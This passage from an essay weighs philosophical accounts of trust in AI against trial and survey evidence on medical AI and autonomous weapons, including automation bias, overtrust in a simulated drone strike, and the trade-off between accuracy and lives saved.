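2. A doctor who knows of a more accurate source than herself ought to defer to it.
3. Patients will then depend on the system's judgement rather than the doctor's.
4. Patients can't trust the system, because it has no motives and it makes no sense to blame it.
5. Patients will therefore have fewer relationships of real trust in medicine.

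For the fourth step, Hatherley draws on much the same accounts of trust as Ryan. He points out that even Hardin, who treated trust as an estimate, wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". If a system's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people will look to blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

The evidence for the first step was thin when Hatherley wrote. A review had found that AI matched clinicians on some diagnostic tasks, but he notes that only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned compared the two on the same test data.

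The second step is easier to defend. Suppose the agent chooses correctly on 90% of nights and the junior doctor on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 22% of nights. The agent is right and the doctor wrong on 13.5% of nights, and the reverse on 8.5%, so the agent is right in about 61% of their disagreements. A doctor who always overruled the agent would do worse than one who always deferred to it. But the junior doctor would still be right in nearly four out of ten disagreements, so a disagreement is also a good reason to ask a third person if there is time.

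The third step is the doubtful one. In one of Hatherley's examples, Dr Smith has managed Brendan's painful chronic illness for 15 years. If she starts using an AI system to choose his drugs, he can still trust her to notice when he is hiding how bad the pain is, and to tell him if nothing is working. She already defers to blood tests without losing his trust. Hatherley would answer that, unlike a blood test, a system that outperforms her does not leave the judgement to her. That is true of the work the system takes over. How much trust patients lose therefore depends on how much of the doctor's judgement remains, and none remains with the bed agent.

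Patients can also be wrong about their doctors. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably thought they had the kind of relationship Hatherley wants to protect.

AI can also affect how much doctors trust patients. Many doctors in the United States use NarxCare, a system that scores how likely a patient is to misuse pain medication. As Durán and Pozzi observe, the score can determine whether a doctor believes what a patient says about her pain. A patient with a high score may lose her doctor's trust without ever having seen the score.

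### Trust as no longer checking

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that Hatherley assumes all trust must be like trust between people. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. A doctor first works with the system until she has a settled view of how often it fails and on which patients. If she then relies on it without putting much effort into revising that view, she trusts it. The system doesn't need any quality that only a human being could have for her to trust it in this sense.

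The trial period gives people better grounds for trusting the agent than Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude requires, but those grounds hold only until an update changes how the agent chooses.

The reply is mostly about doctors, so it also leaves Hatherley's main worry unanswered. After a year with the agent, Dr Lind may trust it in this sense. The injured man has had no trial period and has never monitored the agent, so he can't come to trust it by ceasing to monitor it.

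### Trust as giving discretion

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, objects to this account for a different reason. If trust is just a disposition not to check, Dr Lind alone is to blame when her trust proves unwise. But a firm that persuades doctors to rely on its product surely owes them something.

Nickel thinks his own account, on which trust means giving discretion, explains this better. He takes the idea of discretion from legal philosophy, where a judge has discretion if the rules and the evidence leave a question open and she has the authority to answer it. The hospital has a rule for the bed, but it doesn't specify how much a man with this head injury would gain from intensive care. Dr Lind would normally judge this herself, so she gives the agent discretion if she lets it decide instead. But she doesn't trust the agent if she does this only because the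 alternative is worse, and not because she expects it to answer well.

Nickel adds that a moral obligation can concern an agent without falling on the agent itself. The people who designed the agent and put it on the ward have to ensure that it does its job. Dr Lind may never learn who they are, but Nickel thinks this doesn't prevent trust, because you can trust whoever delivers your parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes the simpler view that talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Nickel's view has the advantage of explaining why Dr Lind looks at the agent's results, rather than the engineers, when she decides how much authority to give it.

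He proposes four questions for judging whether such trust is sound. The bed agent shows what they involve:

1. *What question does the doctor hand over?* Dr Lind asks the agent which of two patients would gain more from the bed. She doesn't ask it whether to discharge a third.
2. *Are there good reasons to hand it over?* The agent may be more accurate than the doctors. Consistency between doctors and lower costs can also count.
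3. *Does the doctor have access to those reasons?* She lacks the full picture if managers are secretly using the agent to compare doctors' performance as well.
4. *Does the authority stay within proper limits?* It may spread if staff use the agent for purposes nobody tested, overlook its mistakes or lose the skill to choose without it.

A hospital might answer these questions well for one task after another, until the agent did most of what doctors now do. Nickel concedes that something valuable might then disappear. He expects doctors to at least keep doing research, because old data go out of date, and managing patients' care. Patients would trust AI mainly because they trusted the doctors who worked with it. That is plausible for Brendan, who will go on seeing Dr Smith, but it offers less to someone who arrives unconscious.

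### Whether patients should care

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, doubts that the dispute matters much. He says that criticising medical AI for being untrustworthy is like criticising your vintage sports car for not loving you back. In his view, people mostly care whether the system is accurate and consistent, and if it consistently does better than doctors, all things considered, doctors ought to follow it.

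Mainz also denies that trust by itself creates obligations. In his example, a clinician tells a patient, Smith, that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith and the clinician are both Jehovah's Witnesses, and Smith refuses. He trusts the clinician not to tell his wife, an atheist, about the option, and he dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Smith's trust morally obliges the clinician to keep this from her. Hatherley could reply that the trust creates an obligation that more important ones can override, as a promise does. But Mainz seems right that a doctor's main duties don't come from her patients' trust. Dr Lind would owe the injured man a careful decision even if he distrusted all doctors.

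### What doctors do with wrong advice

If doctors ought to follow a more accurate system, it matters whether they can still catch its errors. Two recent trials suggest that whether they can depends partly on what the system is used for.

MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram. For the rest, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. In results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

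The obvious danger is that the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, since only one person may then look at her mammogram. In later results from the trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Some of these cancers will have grown since the screening, so not all of them were missed. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and the small difference is not good evidence that it was better. But the results give some assurance that missed cancers did not outweigh the gain. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, which is more protection than Dr Lind's patients have.

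The other trial deliberately gave some doctors bad advice. Qazi and colleagues report it in a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received only correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

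If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. Training had not fully protected them against the errors. A likely cause, which Nickel describes, is that clinicians sometimes start from an automated diagnosis and don't move far enough from it. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. The cases were also on paper, and a real patient might have said something that made a doctor reconsider.

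A person who can reject the agent's choice is therefore a weaker safeguard than she appears. Suppose the agent is wrong on 100 nights in 1,000, and a reviewing doctor would notice 60 of those mistakes if she judged the patients before seeing its choice. If seeing the choice first halves the number she notices, 70 mistakes get through instead of 40. The hospital could ask her to write down her own choice first, but there may not be time for this in an emergency.

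### Why autonomous weapons are hard to trust

Doctors can study how a system performs on patients who aren't trying to deceive it. Heather Roff and David Danks have argued, in slides and in the 2018 article *"Trust but Verify"*, that soldiers face a harder problem. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they consider machines that can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator, recognise changes in their surroundings, and plan beyond the immediate task.

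Roff and Danks distinguish thin from thick trust. To have thin trust in something, you need to know what it will do in familiar conditions, which is all soldiers need from a rifle. To have thick trust, you need to know why the trustee acts as it does, so that you can expect sensible behaviour in conditions neither of you has met. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because a battlefield changes quickly and training can't cover everything.

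An autonomous weapon can behave in new ways even in familiar conditions, so soldiers can't easily predict what it will do. They are also unlikely to understand why it acts as it does, since it may not have anything like human beliefs and desires. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust.

The conclusion holds only if soldiers need to understand each new action. A good record across many unfamiliar conditions could support trust in an agent that assigns beds, even without any insight into its reasons. Such a record is weaker support for trusting a weapon, because in war the enemy has some control over which conditions arise. Suppose a weapon is right about 99% of vehicles in tests, and all its errors involve lorries with a certain kind of cover. An enemy who discovers this can put the cover on every lorry, and the 99% is no longer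 a good guide to what the weapon will do.

Danks gives a similar example in the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. He expects every weapon to have some such weakness, so designers can only hope to make it too difficult to exploit. He adds that developers are good at building systems that work in particular conditions, but less good at building systems that recognise when conditions have changed.

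Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust, which an army might combine. A specialist could handle the weapon, as some soldiers handle dogs. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The army could also change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. The first two would let soldiers learn how the weapon behaves, much as Dr Lind learns over a year on the ward which patients her agent handles badly.

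*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. A weapon that often confuses fighters with civilians might be acceptable for shooting down missiles over open sea, where there are no civilians to hit, but only if it stays where its users intended.

Governments have mostly discussed control instead of trust. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, finds the idea of relying on trust almost absent from the regulatory debate, which concentrates on how people can constrain what a system does. But control still requires some trust. A commander who limits a weapon to one valley for one hour still has to trust it there, although the limits reduce how much depends on that trust.

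### What soldiers and the public object to

Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports experimental evidence that American service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced weapons. Their willingness to do so depends on technical, operational and oversight factors. Better performance may therefore not be enough to earn their trust. RUSI's *Trust in AI* argues that building trust also requires changes in military organisation, command and culture.

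Everett and colleagues, citing a 2022 experimental study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, report that people strongly distrust and disapprove of autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. People could therefore object to such a weapon even if they accepted that it aims better than a soldier.

In a 2015 international survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, 85% of respondents said that nobody should use lethal autonomous weapons offensively, and 67% supported a ban. The most common reason was that only humans should decide to end a life.

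But not everyone's objection is absolute. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that 48% of respondents initially opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones. Because the study combined these two benefits, we can't tell which changed people's minds. Still, the fall suggests that many people weigh the moral objection against what the weapon could achieve. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) also reports that opposition drops when questions give a context and don't present the issue as one of life and death without human control. But questions framed this way may leave out what people object to. None of these surveys measures the views of civilians who would live where the weapons operated.

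### Changing one's mind about a target

People who say they distrust such machines may still follow them. Holbrook and three colleagues tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer.

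When the robot disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions in both experiments, and about two-thirds in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. Making the robot look more human had only a modest effect.

The participants were not irrational to reconsider. If they had thought the robot was as accurate as they were, a disagreement would have left the two answers equally likely to be right, so switching would not have made them less accurate on average. Their mistake was to give that much credit to a robot whose answers contained no information. They also had no results to learn from and no real lives at stake. Trained soldiers might resist the robot more, though the Pakistani doctors were also trained.

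The experiment suggests a risk with weapons that only recommend a target and leave the decision to a person. If she has only a second to look and no other evidence, her approval may add very little to the machine's recommendation. An inquiry could then find that a human made the decision, although the machine had largely determined it.

### Delegating to someone with the same priorities

Better identification won't settle decisions that competent people disagree about. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment to study delegating such decisions. Its first subject was battlefield triage, in which a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree about every injury, so evaluators can't simply count correct answers.

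The programme's researchers measure the priorities of a trusted human decision-maker and try to build an algorithm that shares them. They then show medical professionals decisions made by humans, by matched algorithms and by unmatched ones, without saying which is which, and ask whom they would let decide. If the professionals choose deciders who share their own priorities, then their trust depends partly on similarity, which measures of accuracy don't capture.

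*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) was an early test of whether the matching is possible. Hu and colleagues gave language models 62 triage scenarios involving six attributes, including fairness and how much to weigh whether someone deserves help. They instructed the models to act on a high or low level of each attribute and measured how closely the answers matched that level. Taking a weighted vote over repeated answers improved the overall match. This shows that researchers can partly steer a model's priorities, but not that medics would delegate to it more readily or that they should.

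Shared priorities are a good reason to delegate to an agent if it is also competent. Suppose Dr Lind wants to save the most lives and has two agents to choose from. One shares her aim but misjudges injuries, while the other judges injuries well but treats patients in order of arrival. She would need to compare the choices they actually make, since the agent that shares her aim may save fewer lives.

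It also matters whose priorities the agent shares. A medic might prefer an algorithm that treats soldiers from his own unit first, but a wounded prisoner would fear it for the same reason. If willingness to delegate were the only measure of success, that algorithm could still score very well.

### Where medicine and war differ

The two fields differ in ways that affect how much anyone should stake on trust.

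| | In medicine | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Can people see an error in time? | Often, if a doctor reviews the advice before acting on it | Seldom, once the weapon is out of contact |
| Can they reverse it? | Sometimes, by changing a drug or repeating a scan | Not after a strike |
| Did those at risk consent? | Usually to treatment, though not always to the use of AI | Soldiers to some extent, enemy civilians not at all |
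| Who answers for harm? | The doctor, the hospital or the supplier | Mainly the person who deployed the weapon |

On the first two points, the bed agent is closer to a weapon than to most medical AI, because nobody reviews its choice in time and by morning it is too late to undo. A weapon that only watches a border and calls a soldier may be closer to a screening program.

Errors are also harder to detect afterwards in war. A hospital has the records of both patients, and a panel can take its time debating them. An army may never learn that the man its weapon killed was a farmer, and each error it misses makes the weapon's record look better than it is.

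An off switch may help less than one would expect because, as Danks points out in the Increment interview, an enemy will try to use it too. He wants a person to examine the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to launch it, knowing that it may be impossible to recall. Dr Lind is in a similar position when she goes into the operating theatre, except that her patients will still be in the same two beds, whereas a weapon may stay in the air for hours while people move about below.

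Consent is a bigger difference between medicine and war. A conscious patient can in principle ask how a hospital uses AI and choose another hospital. Civilians in a war zone have no such choice, and they don't gain from the weapon's success the way patients as a group gain from better bed assignments. Nickel's account can explain what a supplier owes the commander who gives the weapon discretion, but not what anyone owes a civilian on the other side, who gave no one discretion. Duties to that civilian must have a basis other than trust, as Mainz argues about duties in general.

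Danks says that in modern Western militaries, the person who deployed a weapon will answer for any harm it causes. He thinks this gives armed forces a strong reason not to use systems they don't trust. That seems true when failures kill their own soldiers or cause a scandal, but the incentive is weaker if the victims are far away and their families have no court to go to. It may also be unfair to hold an officer responsible for behaviour that neither she nor the weapon's designers could have foreseen. She can still answer for launching a weapon she knew to be unpredictable, and her superiors can answer for buying it. According to *Principles into Practice*, the British defence policy JSP 936 requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives, so a commander could at least ask for the latest results.

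### Whether accuracy settles who may decide

Caution about these systems can also lead to deaths. Suppose every night is like the first one, when giving the bed to the wrong patient would lower the expected number of survivors by 0.2. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the junior doctor 85%, relying on the doctor would lead to 50 more wrong choices over 1,000 nights, and so about ten more deaths. A manager who preferred the doctor because she can be trusted in a richer sense would have to justify those deaths to the patients' families.

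The same argument applies to weapons. Suppose soldiers misidentify 5 targets in 100 and an autonomous weapon only 2. In 1,000 strikes, the weapon would make 30 fewer mistakes. But because it puts no pilot at risk, commanders may use it more readily. If they ordered 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, it would make 60 mistakes, 10 more than the soldiers would have made in 1,000. The error rate per strike therefore isn't enough to tell whether a more accurate weapon saves lives.

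The usual reply is that accuracy doesn't give anyone the right to decide. In Mainz's own example, the clinician was right that a transfusion would save Smith, but Smith was still entitled to refuse it. When a decision belongs to a patient, an AI system can advise him but can't overrule him, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

The bed is different, because neither patient has a right to decide who gets it. That decision belongs to the hospital, which already delegates it to the doctor on duty. It may also delegate it to an agent, and if the agent really is better, the deaths this would prevent are a strong reason to do so. But someone has to choose what counts as better. Dr Lind's hospital compares chances of survival. Another might count years of life, which could favour a child over a pensioner whose chance of survival the bed would raise more. Measuring accuracy can't show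 which rule to use, since an agent could follow either one perfectly.

Opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes say that a machine should never decide to kill, however few mistakes it makes. They may mean that a person who kills should have considered what she was doing and be able to answer for it. This is a serious requirement, but a tired soldier who kills a civilian after misreading a shape on a screen has not given the decision much thought either. If autonomous weapons did reduce the total number of such deaths, their opponents would be asking other people to bear a risk for a principle those people might not share.

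Supporters have to prove that reduction with records that armies often can't collect, and enemies will try to change the conditions. Supporters also have to say who will answer to the families of people the weapon kills by mistake. A hospital can meet both requirements before it gives the agent the night shift, by publishing the agent's error rate and naming the managers who accepted that rate.
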